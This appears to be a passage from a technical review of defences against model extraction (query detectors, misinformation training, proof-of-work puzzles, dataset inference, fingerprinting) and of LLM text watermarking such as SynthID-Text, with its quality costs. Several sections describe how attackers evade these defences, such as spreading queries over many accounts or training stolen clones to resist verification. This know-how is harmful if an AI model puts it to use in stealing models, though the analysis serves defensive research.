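Suppose a service receives one million queries, 1% of them are attacks, and the detector flags 90% of attack queries and 1% of benign queries. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 attack queries and 9,900 of the 990,000 benign ones, so benign users receive 52% of the false answers.

The defence could still work well, because nine in ten of the attacker's training labels are false, while a typical customer gets one false answer in a hundred. But the detector would have to flag no more than about one benign query in 1,000 to reduce benign users' share of all false answers to a tenth.

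The detector in this example is better than the confidence threshold that Mei and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, which flagged 5% of benign queries and caught about 66% of attack queries, even when the benign queries were typical images. Applied to the same million queries, that threshold would flag 49,500 benign queries and about 6,600 attack queries, so benign users would get 88% of the false answers. The same arithmetic applies to any service that treats flagged requests worse, including commercial language models such as Claude Fable 5.

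### Four later defences

Later work changed different parts of the design. *D-ADD*, an extended version of the paper by Mei and colleagues, assesses accounts instead of single queries, and *Model-Guardian* adapts its answers to a user's record. Isolation and Induction, a method by Guo and colleagues, moves the extra computation into training. *MISLEADER*, by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), drops the out-of-distribution assumption. The table gives each paper's reported accuracy for benign users before and after protection.

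| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Extra work per query | Extra work in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-ADD | 94.27% → 94.27% | 74.53% → 74.16% | under 5 milliseconds | none |
| Model-Guardian | 95.54% → 95.54% | 78.52% → 78.52% | about 77 milliseconds, plus three detector networks | three detector networks |
| Isolation and Induction | 94.71% → 94.32% | 76.63% → 75.50% | none | about 12 times the usual time |
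| MISLEADER | 94.91% → 95.46% | 76.71% → 78.15% | three networks instead of one | three networks, each trained against a simulated clone |

All of these accuracies come from ordinary test pictures, so they have the same blind spot as the original result.

### Judging a user by many queries

A single odd picture says little about who sent it, but a run of odd pictures from one account says more. D-ADD keeps the features of each account's latest N queries, usually 16 or 32, and compares them with the training data class by class. For each class c it stores the average μ_c and the covariance matrix Σ_c (which describes how the features spread around their average) of the training pictures. It computes the same two quantities, m_c and S_c, for the account's recent queries that the model placed in that class. The suspicion score is

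Σ_c (n_c/N) · [‖μ_c − m_c‖² + tr(Σ_c + S_c − 2(Σ_cS_c)^(1/2))],

where n_c is the number of recent queries in class c. The first term in the brackets compares the averages and the second compares the spreads. An account that sends only cats and dogs isn't penalised for leaving out the other classes, because the sum covers only the classes that occur in its queries. If the score exceeds a threshold, the API returns a random label.

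This separates honest from hostile queries much better than confidence does. In Mei and colleagues' test with STL-10 photographs, only about 1% of attack queries passed when 95% of honest ones were accepted. The extended version shifts each query's features towards the class centres, to help users whose pictures differ from the training data in background or resolution. This change cut the share of attack queries that passed from 8% to 2% on digits from another source, but raised it from 1% to almost 6% on the STL-10 photographs. The CIFAR-10 clone had an accuracy of 12.42%, little better than guessing among ten classes.

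*D-ADD* reduces accuracy for users only slightly, but by more than the paper claims. The text gives a worst-case drop of under 0.1%, while the accuracy table shows drops of 0.28 points for handwritten digits and 0.37 for CIFAR-100. An account with 64 stored queries needs only 64 KB of storage.

The larger risk is that judging whole accounts concentrates the harm on particular users. If a hospital with unusual scanners goes over the threshold, it receives random labels for as long as its recent pictures look suspicious, and with ten classes about 90% of those labels would be wrong. *D-ADD* tests whether the detector recognises honest users with unusual pictures, but doesn't report the accuracy of the answers they receive. Attackers can spread queries over many accounts, though *D-ADD* estimates that they would need thousands and notes that providers often limit how many accounts a person can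 open.

Model-Guardian instead looks for queries from attackers who have no real pictures and make them with a generator network. Such pictures contain faint artefacts, and three detector networks, trained on 120,000 real and generated pictures in total, check for them. If any of the three flags a picture, the API adds the same number r to every probability and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With ten classes and r = 0.5, a confidence of 1 drops to 0.25, and each of the other classes gets about 0.08. The order of the classes never changes, so the table shows no loss of accuracy.

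The detectors wrongly flag about 4% of real pictures. *Model-Guardian* says these users are unaffected because they need only the top label or the order of the classes. But a customer who sends answers with confidence below 0.5 to human review would have to review every flagged picture, because with 100 classes a flagged answer's confidence can be at most about 0.03.

Most of the protection comes from cutting off suspicious accounts. Once an account has sent 50,000 queries, Model-Guardian ends its service if more than half were flagged. The attackers in the experiments had planned 10 or 20 million queries. Flattening the probabilities without the detectors or the cut-off left CIFAR-10 clones from the four strongest attacks at 53% to 62% accuracy. With the cut-off but no flattening, clones from the five attacks tested reached only 14% to 19%, close to the result for the full defence. An owner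 could therefore skip the flattening and lose little protection, which would spare the wrongly flagged 4%.

With a false-alarm rate of 4%, a customer who sends ordinary photographs is very unlikely to reach the 50% threshold. But the rule would close the account of a customer who has a legitimate reason to classify generated pictures, because the detectors also recognise the output of popular image generators. *Model-Guardian* calls its overhead minimal, but the 77 milliseconds in the table cover only preparing one 256 × 256-pixel picture for the detectors, and that is already at least 15 times D-ADD's delay.

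### Defences without a detector

Isolation and Induction builds the protection into the victim model itself. The owner trains the model on a sum of three losses:

L = L_ben + γ₁L_iso + γ₂L_ind.

L_ben is the usual classification loss, and γ₁ and γ₂ control how much the other two losses count. L_iso is large when the true labels and the victim model's answers would move a simulated clone's weights in the same direction. L_ind trains the victim model to give nearly the same answers as the simulated clone on unrelated pictures. Guo and colleagues leave the clone untrained, so a real attacker who sends unfamiliar pictures gets answers much like those of an untrained network and learns little from them.

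The results depend on whether the attacker sees probabilities or only top labels. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a clone trained on probabilities fell from 50.89% to 9.71%, while that of a clone trained only on top labels fell from 27.44% to 22.01%. Adaptive Misinformation did better against the label-trained clone, holding its accuracy to 15.99%. Honest users with unusual inputs probably also get less informative answers, because the method still treats unfamiliar pictures as hostile, but Guo and colleagues don't measure this.

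Whether the longer training of Isolation and Induction saves computing time overall depends on how many queries the model answers. Ten training passes through CIFAR-10 took 156 seconds for an ordinary model, 551 for Adaptive Misinformation and 1,892 for Isolation and Induction. Over the 150 passes that Guo and colleagues used, Isolation and Induction would need about 5.6 hours more than Adaptive Misinformation. If running the misinformation model takes two milliseconds per query, it would take about ten million queries to make up the difference.

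Cheng and colleagues object to the assumption itself. Large models now learn from broad public data, and an attacker may have similar data, in which case nothing about a query reveals its purpose. Their defence therefore treats all queries alike. The owner replaces the original model with a network d, trained to agree with the original f on the training pictures and to be hard for a simulated clone s to imitate:

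min over d, max over s: E[L(f(x), d(x))] − λ E[L(s(x̃), d(x̃))].

Here x̃ is a cropped, flipped or recoloured training picture that stands in for the attacker's unknown queries, and λ balances the two aims. The owner trains three such networks with different designs and returns the average of their probabilities.

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a clone trained on probabilities fell from 87.36% to 40.70%, and that of a clone trained only on top labels fell from 84.67% to 71.04%. Both attacks used generated queries, which a detector of unfamiliar inputs might also have caught. Against attackers with data similar to the training set, Cheng and colleagues report an advantage of more than five points over other defences in many cases.

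MISLEADER is the only one of the four defences that made the service more accurate in its own tests, by 0.55 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.44 on CIFAR-100. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain to combining several networks, which often improves accuracy even without a defence. A fairer baseline would be an unprotected average of the same three networks. If that average were more accurate than MISLEADER, the difference would be the accuracy lost to the defence, which a comparison with a single unprotected model doesn't show. The owner also has to run three networks for every query, though they may be smaller than the original, and Cheng and colleagues leave reducing the training overhead to future work.

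## Calibrated proof of work, unchanged answers that take longer to obtain

The preventive defences described so far change at least some of the model's answers. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, propose leaving every answer unchanged but requiring the customer's computer to solve a puzzle before receiving it. The puzzles take computing time and get harder as the customer's queries extract more information from the model. The original model still supplies every label, so agreement with the unprotected service is 100%.

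### The puzzle

The puzzle comes from HashCash, which bitcoin also uses for mining. The server sends a string, and the customer's computer tries suffixes until one makes the hash of the whole string begin with k zero bits. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, while the server needs only one hash to check the solution.

The original HashCash counted zeros in hexadecimal notation, where each extra zero multiplies the work by 16. Five zeros usually took less than a second, six could take 20 seconds or more, and seven up to 511 seconds. Dziedzic and colleagues count binary zeros instead, so each extra zero only doubles the work.

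Solving times depend heavily on luck, because the standard deviation of the number of attempts is about as large as the average. Roughly one puzzle in 20 takes more than three times the average, which matters to an application that needs every answer quickly.

### How much a query reveals

Dziedzic and colleagues estimate what a query reveals using a method from differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much outputs can reveal about any single training example. The method, PATE, divides the training data into separate parts, trains one network on each, and has the networks vote on the class of every query.

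If nearly all of them agree, no single training picture had much influence on the result, so the answer reveals little. A close vote reveals more. PATE bases the privacy cost on the probability that random noise of size σ would overturn the vote:

½ Σᵢ erfc((n* − nᵢ) / 2σ)

Here n* is the number of votes for the winning class, and the sum runs over the other classes, with nᵢ votes each. The function erfc falls from 1 towards 0 as the winner's lead grows. Dziedzic and colleagues used 250 networks and σ = 10 for handwritten digits. With these settings, a vote of 130 to 120 gives a probability of 0.24, and a vote of 240 to 10 gives almost zero.

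The owner has to train the voting networks in addition to the victim model. Each network trains on only a small part of the data, so training all of them takes roughly as much computation as one more ordinary training run, if they have the same design as the victim model.

### Calibration on benign traffic

The owner records how the privacy cost builds up for ordinary customers and fits a model that predicts the total from the number of queries. For each account, x is the absolute difference between the actual and the predicted total. The time a puzzle should take is

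f(x) = aˣ, with a = 1.0075 in the experiments.

A second fitted line converts that time into a number of zero bits. Dziedzic and colleagues chose the parameter *a* so that a benign user's total time would at most double, so the "up to 2x" in their abstract is a limit they set in advance. Their reported attack times are far shorter than this formula gives for their reported privacy costs, so their software probably rescales or caps *x*.

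Because x is an absolute difference, an account can also get harder puzzles when its queries reveal less than expected. One attack on the digit classifier had a lower privacy cost than benign traffic (2,422 against 2,576) but took longer, at 91.1 seconds against 83.9. An honest customer who submits unusually easy pictures would presumably be slowed down too.

### Measured slowdowns

The table shows how many times longer the queries took with puzzles than without. SVHN is a collection of house numbers from street photographs. The benign users sent 9,000 to 24,000 randomly chosen pictures from the same source as the victim model's training data.

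| Sender | Handwritten digits | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign user | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| Attacker with genuine pictures | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.24 |
| Attacker with unrelated pictures | 289 | 40 | 161 |
| Attacker with generated pictures | 19 | 4.8 | 9.2 |

The attacker with genuine pictures waited no longer than a benign user and got the best clones. With 8,000 queries and extra unlabelled pictures, the CIFAR-10 clone reached 91.7% accuracy in 163 seconds, compared with 95.6% for the victim model. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that an attacker may be unable to collect such pictures, but the defence achieves very little where they are easy to find.

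The large multiples for the other attackers seem less prohibitive when converted to hours. An attacker with 30,000 unrelated pictures needed about 24 hours instead of eight minutes and got a CIFAR-10 clone with 87.8% accuracy. One day of processor time is a small obstacle to copying a valuable model, and the attacker can split the puzzles among several machines.

An attacker who knew the exact privacy cost of each query could also choose queries with a low privacy cost. In a test on SVHN with a different estimate of that cost, such an attacker sent 25,000 unrelated pictures in 254 seconds, slightly less than the 257 seconds for a benign user, and the clone reached 88.3%. The same strategy still led to long delays on the other two datasets. An attacker normally can't calculate the privacy cost, because doing so requires the victim's training data.

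### The slowdown that the comparison leaves out

The multiples for benign users seem to compare the protected service with and without puzzles, with the privacy estimate running in both cases. Dziedzic and colleagues separately timed batches of 64 queries with and without the estimate. The estimate raised the time from 0.214 to 0.464 seconds for digits, from 0.250 to 2.167 for SVHN and from 0.249 to 1.031 for CIFAR-10. The "without puzzles" times behind the table are within about 3% of the slower figures, so they apparently include the estimate.

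Benign users would then wait about 2.5 times as long as on an undefended service for digits, 5.2 times for CIFAR-10 and 9.2 times for SVHN. Most of this extra time is work on the owner's servers, so the defence also increases the owner's computing load. Simpler estimates based on the model's own probabilities added almost no time, but an attacker who sees those probabilities can calculate the same estimates.

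Few customers would object to the delay on ordinary queries. For 1,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, at the measured rates, the model alone needs about 4 seconds, the privacy estimate adds 12.6 and the puzzles add 3.8, for a total of about 20 seconds. With a faster estimate, which uses votes from the training pictures most similar to the query, 1,000 queries took 7.2 seconds without puzzles and 9.0 with them.

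A customer with unfamiliar pictures, such as the hospital with unusual scanners, could wait much longer. The attacker with unrelated pictures spent an average of 2.7 seconds per query, or about 44 minutes per 1,000. The first 1,000 may go faster, because the delay grows as queries accumulate. The hospital is still better off than under Adaptive Misinformation, because it eventually gets the right answer and can see that something is slowing it down.

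### Phones, batteries and multiple accounts

Dziedzic and colleagues ran their experiments on machines with server processors, and they acknowledge that users with faster hardware solve the puzzles sooner. A phone that computes hashes at a tenth of the speed would need 38 seconds for the puzzles in the 1,000-query example instead of 3.8. The total would be about 54 seconds, more than three times the 16.5 seconds without puzzles, so a limit of 2 set on a server doesn't hold on a phone.

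The battery drain depends on which pictures the customer sends. If the phone's processor draws 3 watts and the battery stores 15 watt-hours, the puzzles for 1,000 ordinary pictures use about 0.2% of a charge. The puzzles for unrelated pictures would, on average, empty the battery after about 700 queries.

Dziedzic and colleagues suggest using proof of elapsed time to save energy. The customer's processor stays reserved for a set period without doing any work, and a secure component certifies that the time has passed. The customer waits just as long as with proof of work and needs a processor with the right security features, or a cloud service that has one.

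Puzzle difficulty depends on each account's total, so attackers have a reason to split their queries across several accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that the attacker must still solve puzzles on every account, but those puzzles would be easier. By their formula, one account with x = 1,000 has a puzzle time of about 1,760 units, whereas ten accounts with x = 100 have about 2 units each. They suggest setting the difficulty for each query separately, which would remove this advantage, but leave testing that to future work. An honest user would then have to solve a full-difficulty puzzle for every unusual image, even after thousands of ordinary ones.

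Wang and colleagues list proof of work among the defences that log users' queries and so increase the risk of a privacy leak. That risk seems small here, since the owner only has to store each account's accumulated privacy cost, which is a single number.

### Dataset inference, proof without a mark

An owner can also try to prove theft afterwards, without changing the answers or the waiting time. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) looks for traces that the owner's training data leaves in any stolen copy, whereas the watermarks in earlier sections require a change to the model or its answers.

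A classifier divides the space of possible pictures into regions, one or more for each class. Training tends to move the boundaries between regions away from the training pictures, so it takes a larger change to a training picture than to a new one to alter the model's answer. Maini and colleagues expect a stolen copy to retain some of this difference.

A linear model illustrates the effect. Each example consists of a signal that determines its class, plus D irrelevant random numbers with variance σ². Training adds each example's random numbers to the model's weights, which makes the model's confidence margin larger for training examples than for new ones, by Dσ² on average. The random numbers from all the other examples obscure this difference for any single example, but averaging over many examples can reveal it.

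To test a suspect model, the owner takes equal numbers of private training pictures and public ones. For each picture, the owner adds random noise in growing steps until the suspect model's label changes, records the distance, and repeats this in 30 random directions. A small network, trained beforehand on the owner's model, turns the 30 distances into a score. The owner then compares the scores of the private and public pictures with a statistical test, which returns either "stolen" or "inconclusive".

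The victim model needs no retraining and loses no accuracy, even if it has been deployed for years. Maini and colleagues report more than 99% confidence that a model was stolen after revealing only 50 training images.

Extraction through an API was among the hardest kinds of theft to detect. For CIFAR-100 clones made this way, a test with ten private pictures and no access to the suspect model's weights gave p-values of around 0.1, meaning that a model that wasn't stolen would show a difference at least this large about 10% of the time. That is too often to support an accusation, so the owner would have to reveal more pictures or gain access to the weights.

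Verification also takes up to 30,000 queries for 100 pictures, as many as the CIFAR-10 extraction that took 24 hours. Maini and colleagues found that ten directions per picture are usually enough, which would cut the queries to about a third. If the suspect model is a commercial service, the owner has to pay for the queries.

### Innocent models judged stolen

False accusations are a more serious problem, because the harm falls on developers who have never used the victim's service. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, return to the linear model and calculate how often the test accuses an independent one. If the owner reveals k of m training examples and sets the threshold to balance both kinds of error, the probability is

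1 − Φ(√(kD) / 2√(2m)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With D = 10 and 50,000 training examples, it is 49% when the owner reveals ten examples and still 31% when the owner reveals 10,000. A larger D would lower it, but Szyller and colleagues show that with a weak signal a large D also makes the model inaccurate. The owner can therefore reduce false accusations only by giving up a large part of the private data.

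The practical test replaces that threshold with a maximum rate of false accusations, such as 1%, and returns "inconclusive" when the evidence is too weak. Maini and colleagues tested an independent control model for each of the two CIFAR datasets. Both gave p-values above 0.5, so neither was accused.

*Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports the opposite result with more similar training data. Li and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training set into two halves with no images in common and trained a network of a different design on each. Dataset inference flagged each network as stolen from the other, with p-values of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. The paper proposes a competing method, but Szyller and colleagues also found confident false accusations when they tested without access to the suspect model's weights.

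Two companies that photograph the same kinds of product could easily have data as similar as two halves of CIFAR-10. A tiny p-value is therefore weak evidence of theft unless the owner has tested independent models trained on comparable data. The owner would have to find or train those models.

A thief can escape detection by training the stolen model to withstand small manipulations of its inputs. When Szyller and colleagues did this, the stolen model's accuracy fell by about 6 to 13 percentage points.

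### Fingerprints of language models

Dataset inference is a form of fingerprinting. Liu and colleagues group language model fingerprints by what the verifier can examine. Some compare the models' weights. HuRef, for example, still recognises a model after someone has reordered its weights. Others compare the network's internal activations. Behavioural fingerprints require only API access. LLMmap sends a few chosen prompts and identifies the model version from the replies, but random word choice, safety refusals and hidden instructions from the service's operator can change the replies.

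Although fingerprinting adds nothing to the model, Liu and colleagues ask researchers to report how much work it takes to extract and store reference fingerprints and to run each check. Comparing a suspect model with many candidates can take so much work that an accurate method becomes impractical.

They also recommend reporting the share of copies a method catches at a fixed maximum rate of false accusations. That rate has to be very low if an owner checks many models. At 1%, an owner who checked 1,000 independent models would wrongly accuse about ten developers, and clearing each one would require further queries or a human audit.

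## SynthID-Text, a watermark in the words of a language model

SynthID-Text is a watermark that Google has used in the text of its Gemini chatbot since 2024. It changes how the service picks each word, without changing the model's weights, so that someone with a secret key can later recognise the text. It is meant to identify text that a model wrote, not to catch a clone of the model. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) reports that the watermark causes no loss of text quality.

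The EU AI Act has required providers to mark generated content since 2 August 2026. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said every Claude model released after that date marks its text with a method based on SynthID-Text, and that users can't turn the watermark off.

### How a language model picks its next word

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 entries or more. At each step the network gives every token k a score lₖ, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

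pₖ = exp(lₖ) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ)

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Before the draw, it may discard unlikely tokens or change a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens.

Suppose a model has written "Tomorrow will be" and gives "sunny" a probability of 0.40, "warm" 0.30, "cold" 0.20 and "mild" 0.10. Any of the four would make a reasonable sentence, so the software can let a secret key influence the draw. Over a long passage, the words that the key favours turn up more often than chance would explain. (Antidistillation sampling interferes with the same draw, but to make the text harder to learn from.)

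### The green-list method

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share γ of all tokens, and a red list. The method adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, then samples the next token as usual. This multiplies each green token's probability by e^δ before all probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

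If "warm" and "mild" are green and δ is 2, their probabilities are multiplied by 7.39 before the rescaling. "Warm" goes from 0.30 to 0.62 and "mild" from 0.10 to 0.21, while "sunny" drops from 0.40 to 0.11 and "cold" from 0.20 to 0.06. *Optimizing watermarks for large language models* (2023) gives the general formula. If the green tokens have a total probability of Γ, it rises by

Γ(1 − Γ)(e^δ − 1) / (1 − Γ + Γe^δ),

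which is 0.43 in this case. The L1 distance between the old and new probabilities is twice that, or 0.86, so this is a large distortion by the standards of prediction poisoning. A reader wouldn't notice it, because "warm" is as good a word as "sunny".

To detect the mark, a program rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. In a text of T tokens with G green ones, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

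Unmarked text exceeds z = 4 about three times in 100,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated news text in passages of about 200 tokens with OPT-1.3B, a small model by current standards. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, an average of 159.5 tokens were green, which gives a z of 8.4. The test detected 98.4% of these passages, compared with 76.7% when δ = 1. A larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect but changes the text more from what the model would otherwise have written.

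"A Watermark for Large Language Models" describes the effect on quality as negligible, based on perplexity computed with a somewhat larger model. The method has little effect on predictable text. For example, "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama", and a bias of 2 toward green words can't change that even when "Obama" is red.

Small changes can still add up where every token has to be right. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.999 at each step, it writes a 100-token program correctly 90% of the time without a watermark. With δ = 2 and half of the other tokens green, the chance of a wrong token rises from 0.10% to 0.42% when the correct one is red and falls to 0.06% when it is green. The average is 0.24%, which lowers the chance of a correct program to 79%.

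### Tournament sampling, step by step

SynthID-Text replaces the biased draw with a knockout tournament between candidate tokens. The software hashes the last four tokens together with the secret key to get a seed, then uses the seed to compute m functions, g₁ to g_m. Each function gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 that looks random to anyone without the key.

It then draws 2ᵐ candidates from the model's probabilities, and the same token may appear many times. It pairs the candidates at random and keeps the one in each pair with the higher score under g₁, breaking ties at random. It repeats this with the remaining candidates under g₂, and so on until one is left, which becomes the next token.

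Suppose that in a single round "warm" and "mild" score 1, the other two words score 0, and Γ is again the total probability of the words that score 1. A word that scores 1 can lose only to another word that scores 1, so the round multiplies its probability by 2 − Γ. A word that scores 0 wins only if both candidates score 0, which multiplies its probability by 1 − Γ. With Γ = 0.4, the factors are 1.6 and 0.6.

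The next table compares this with the green-list method. The "average" columns give the mean of this result and the result for the opposite assignment, in which "sunny" and "cold" are the favoured words.

| Word | Model | Green list, δ = 2 | Green list, average | One round | One round, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| warm | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
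| cold | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| mild | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The tournament average exactly equals the model's probabilities, whatever they are, because a word's factor is 2 − Γ under one assignment and Γ under the opposite one, and these average to 1. The green-list average differs from the model's probabilities because the bias shifts some probability from the most likely word to less likely ones.

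Dathathri and colleagues usually use 30 rounds. Drawing 2³⁰ candidates, about a billion, would be impractical, but the software can apply the two factors to the whole list of probabilities 30 times and draw once at the end.

The detector recomputes the scores and takes their mean over all T tokens and m rounds:

Score(x) = (1/mT) Σₜ Σ_ℓ g_ℓ(xₜ, rₜ),

where rₜ is the seed at step t. The mean is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. The detector needs the key but not the language model. A stronger version of the watermark puts three or more candidates into each match. It is easier to detect, but the averages no longer come out right. With three candidates, "sunny" would have an average probability of 0.384 in the example instead of 0.40.

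### What "non-distortionary" guarantees

Dathathri and colleagues note that researchers have used "non-distortionary" for several different properties, and they separate them by how much text each one covers.

For a single token, non-distortion means that the probability of each possible next token, averaged over random seeds, equals the model's own. Two-candidate tournaments have this property, but it isn't enough for a whole response. The seed depends on the previous four tokens, so if the same four appear twice in a response, the seed repeats and the same words are favoured again. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports a related problem with green lists, where hashing fewer previous tokens leads to more repetitive text.

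The guarantee for a single response is that every complete text is as likely with the watermark as without it, averaged over keys. SynthID-Text achieves this by leaving the next token unwatermarked whenever the last four tokens have already served as a seed in the same response. Google's experiments use this version.

When the guarantee extends to several responses, it preserves their joint probability, so the set is as varied as it would be without the watermark. To provide this guarantee, the service has to remember the seeds from earlier responses and leave more text unmarked, which takes more computation and makes detection harder. The version in Google's experiments doesn't provide it, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that this version makes responses to the same prompt somewhat less varied.

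In the weather example, two unmarked completions of "Tomorrow will be" use the same word 30% of the time. With one tournament round and a fixed key, both completions have the same seed, and they match about 37% of the time, averaged over the two assignments in the table. More rounds raise this figure further. After 30 rounds, one of two equally likely words would usually have most of the probability.

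This doesn't harm a user who asks one question, but it matters more to someone who asks for ten slogans or a developer who generates several versions of a program and keeps the one that passes the tests. Nemecek and colleagues note that implementations can reduce the problem by varying the seed.

All three guarantees hold on average over keys or seeds, but a deployed service may use the same key for a long time. After a particular run of four tokens, that key may favour a poor word every time. Other keys would favour different words, so the average would still be right, but customers only get text generated with the key in use.

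### Nearly 20 million Gemini responses

Google tested the one-response version on live traffic, sending a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without a watermark. Users could rate any response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Dathathri and colleagues analysed about 20 million responses across both groups. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both were well within the 95% confidence intervals.

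The article gives neither the rates themselves nor the width of the intervals. It defines both rates as shares of all thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they should add up to 100% and the two differences should be the same size. Either rounding explains the mismatch or the calculation differed from the description.

Without the confidence intervals, a reader can't tell how large a loss the test would have detected. The precision depends on the number of ratings, not the number of responses, and users leave most responses unrated. If 1% of the responses were rated and 70% of the ratings were positive, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about ±0.4 percentage points. That would still be precise enough to rule out a general decline in quality that users would notice.

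The test would not reveal a loss confined to one kind of task. If 5% of the ratings were for code and the watermark lowered approval of code by three points, the overall rate would fall by 0.15 points, well inside that interval. Ratings also can't reveal errors that users don't recognise, such as a wrong drug name in a fluent answer. Since people rate one response at a time, the test does not measure variety across responses, the only loss Dathathri and colleagues expected.

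Nemecek and colleagues point out that this configuration should match unmarked text by construction. The live test is therefore mainly evidence that Google implemented the method correctly. Nobody outside the company has been able to check the data.

Dathathri and colleagues also ran a smaller test with published data. Raters compared marked and unmarked answers from Gemma 7B, an openly available Google model, to 3,000 questions that call for an explanation. The raters showed no significant preference for either on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

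### The delay per token

Gemma 7B took 15.527 milliseconds per token without SynthID-Text and 15.615 with 30 tournament rounds, an increase of 0.57%. The watermark adds about 0.04 seconds to a 500-token answer, which takes about 7.8 seconds in total. The green-list method added 0.28%. The extra computation doesn't grow with model size, so the relative delay is smaller for larger models.

Commercial services often speed up generation with speculative sampling, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Dathathri and colleagues offer two ways to combine this with the watermark. They recommend one for services where speed matters, since it keeps generation fast, though it may weaken the watermark. The other preserves the watermark but may slow generation. In Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), Google's Pushmeet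 Kohli lists using little computation as one of three requirements for a watermarking tool, and SynthID-Text clearly meets it.

### Prose and code in 2026

Early evidence that watermarking harms a model's output came mostly from individual tasks. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) cites studies from 2024 in which watermarking cut task accuracy by 10 to 20%. Nemecek and colleagues cite earlier work on code, where a watermark that biases every token made more programs fail their tests. Leaving predictable tokens unmarked largely fixed this.

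Nemecek and colleagues later tested the non-distortionary version of SynthID-Text on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 open-ended questions, they generated one watermarked answer and two unwatermarked answers with different random seeds. Comparing the two unwatermarked answers shows how much ordinary runs differ, a control that most of the classifier studies lacked.

The watermark caused no detected loss on prose. Perplexity fell by 0.3% for both Gemma and Llama, with 95% intervals within three points of zero. Changing only the seed moved Llama's perplexity by 1.5%. A language model judged most pairs of marked and unmarked answers a tie. The marked answers had an overall win rate of 50.1% for Gemma and 51.5% for Llama, where 50% means no preference.

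For code, they used 364 programming problems with ten attempts at each.

| Model | Programs that pass, unmarked | Programs that pass, marked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.4% | 61.8% | +0.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 60.7% | −3.1 points |

The interval for Llama excludes zero and extends slightly beyond a loss of five points, the limit that Nemecek and colleagues had set in advance for calling the two versions equivalent. They summarize the loss on code as three points, but the data are also compatible with a loss of five. A non-distortionary watermark shouldn't lower the average score, but this guarantee holds only when averaged over keys. The experiment seems to have used only one set of keys, so another set might have raised the score. Repeating the test with several sets would show whether the loss depends on the keys.

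The watermark was hard to detect in code. Nemecek and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, and got 0.55 and 0.57 for code, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 for prose. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

### Medical answers and hidden errors

Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable result with stronger watermarks in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*. They tested five schemes on medical exam questions, some with images, and had another language model check the reasoning as well as the final choice. For this check, they set each scheme to the lowest strength at which a detector caught at least 99% of watermarked answers while flagging 1% of unwatermarked ones. For SynthID-Text, this required the distortionary version.

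The table shows three of the worst-affected models. DipMark is a non-distortionary scheme from other researchers. "Flawed but correct" is the share of questions where the model chose the right option but gave an explanation with at least one flagged error. The last column gives the increase in invented medical terms, such as drugs that don't exist, per 100 questions.

| Model and watermark | Accuracy | Flawed but correct | Extra invented terms |
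|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B, none | 81.4% | 11.4% | – |
| with SynthID-Text | 78.2% | 26.3% | 6.6 |
| with green list | 80.7% | 20.9% | 1.5 |
| with DipMark | 80.5% | 15.0% | 0.1 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B, none | 73.6% | 12.9% | – |
| with SynthID-Text | 62.2% | 27.5% | 13.6 |
| with green list | 56.2% | 17.1% | 1.9 |
| with DipMark | 72.5% | 14.4% | 0.4 |
| Lingshu-7B (images), none | 23.9% | 13.7% | – |
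| with SynthID-Text | 21.8% | 19.2% | 39.2 |
| with green list | 23.1% | 19.7% | 13.2 |
| with DipMark | 24.9% | 15.1% | 0.3 |

Most of the damage to Phi-4 doesn't show up in its accuracy. With the watermark, its exam score fell by only 3.2 points, but the number of correct answers with errors in their explanations more than doubled. The watermarked texts in the study included "pentaprazole" for the stomach drug pantoprazole and "plutonium channels" for potassium channels. Such errors are easy to miss in fluent text.

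Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, and a physician independently annotated 650 outputs without knowing which were watermarked. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.75 for invented terms but only 0.42 for real terms used wrongly, so the figures for invented terms are more reliable.

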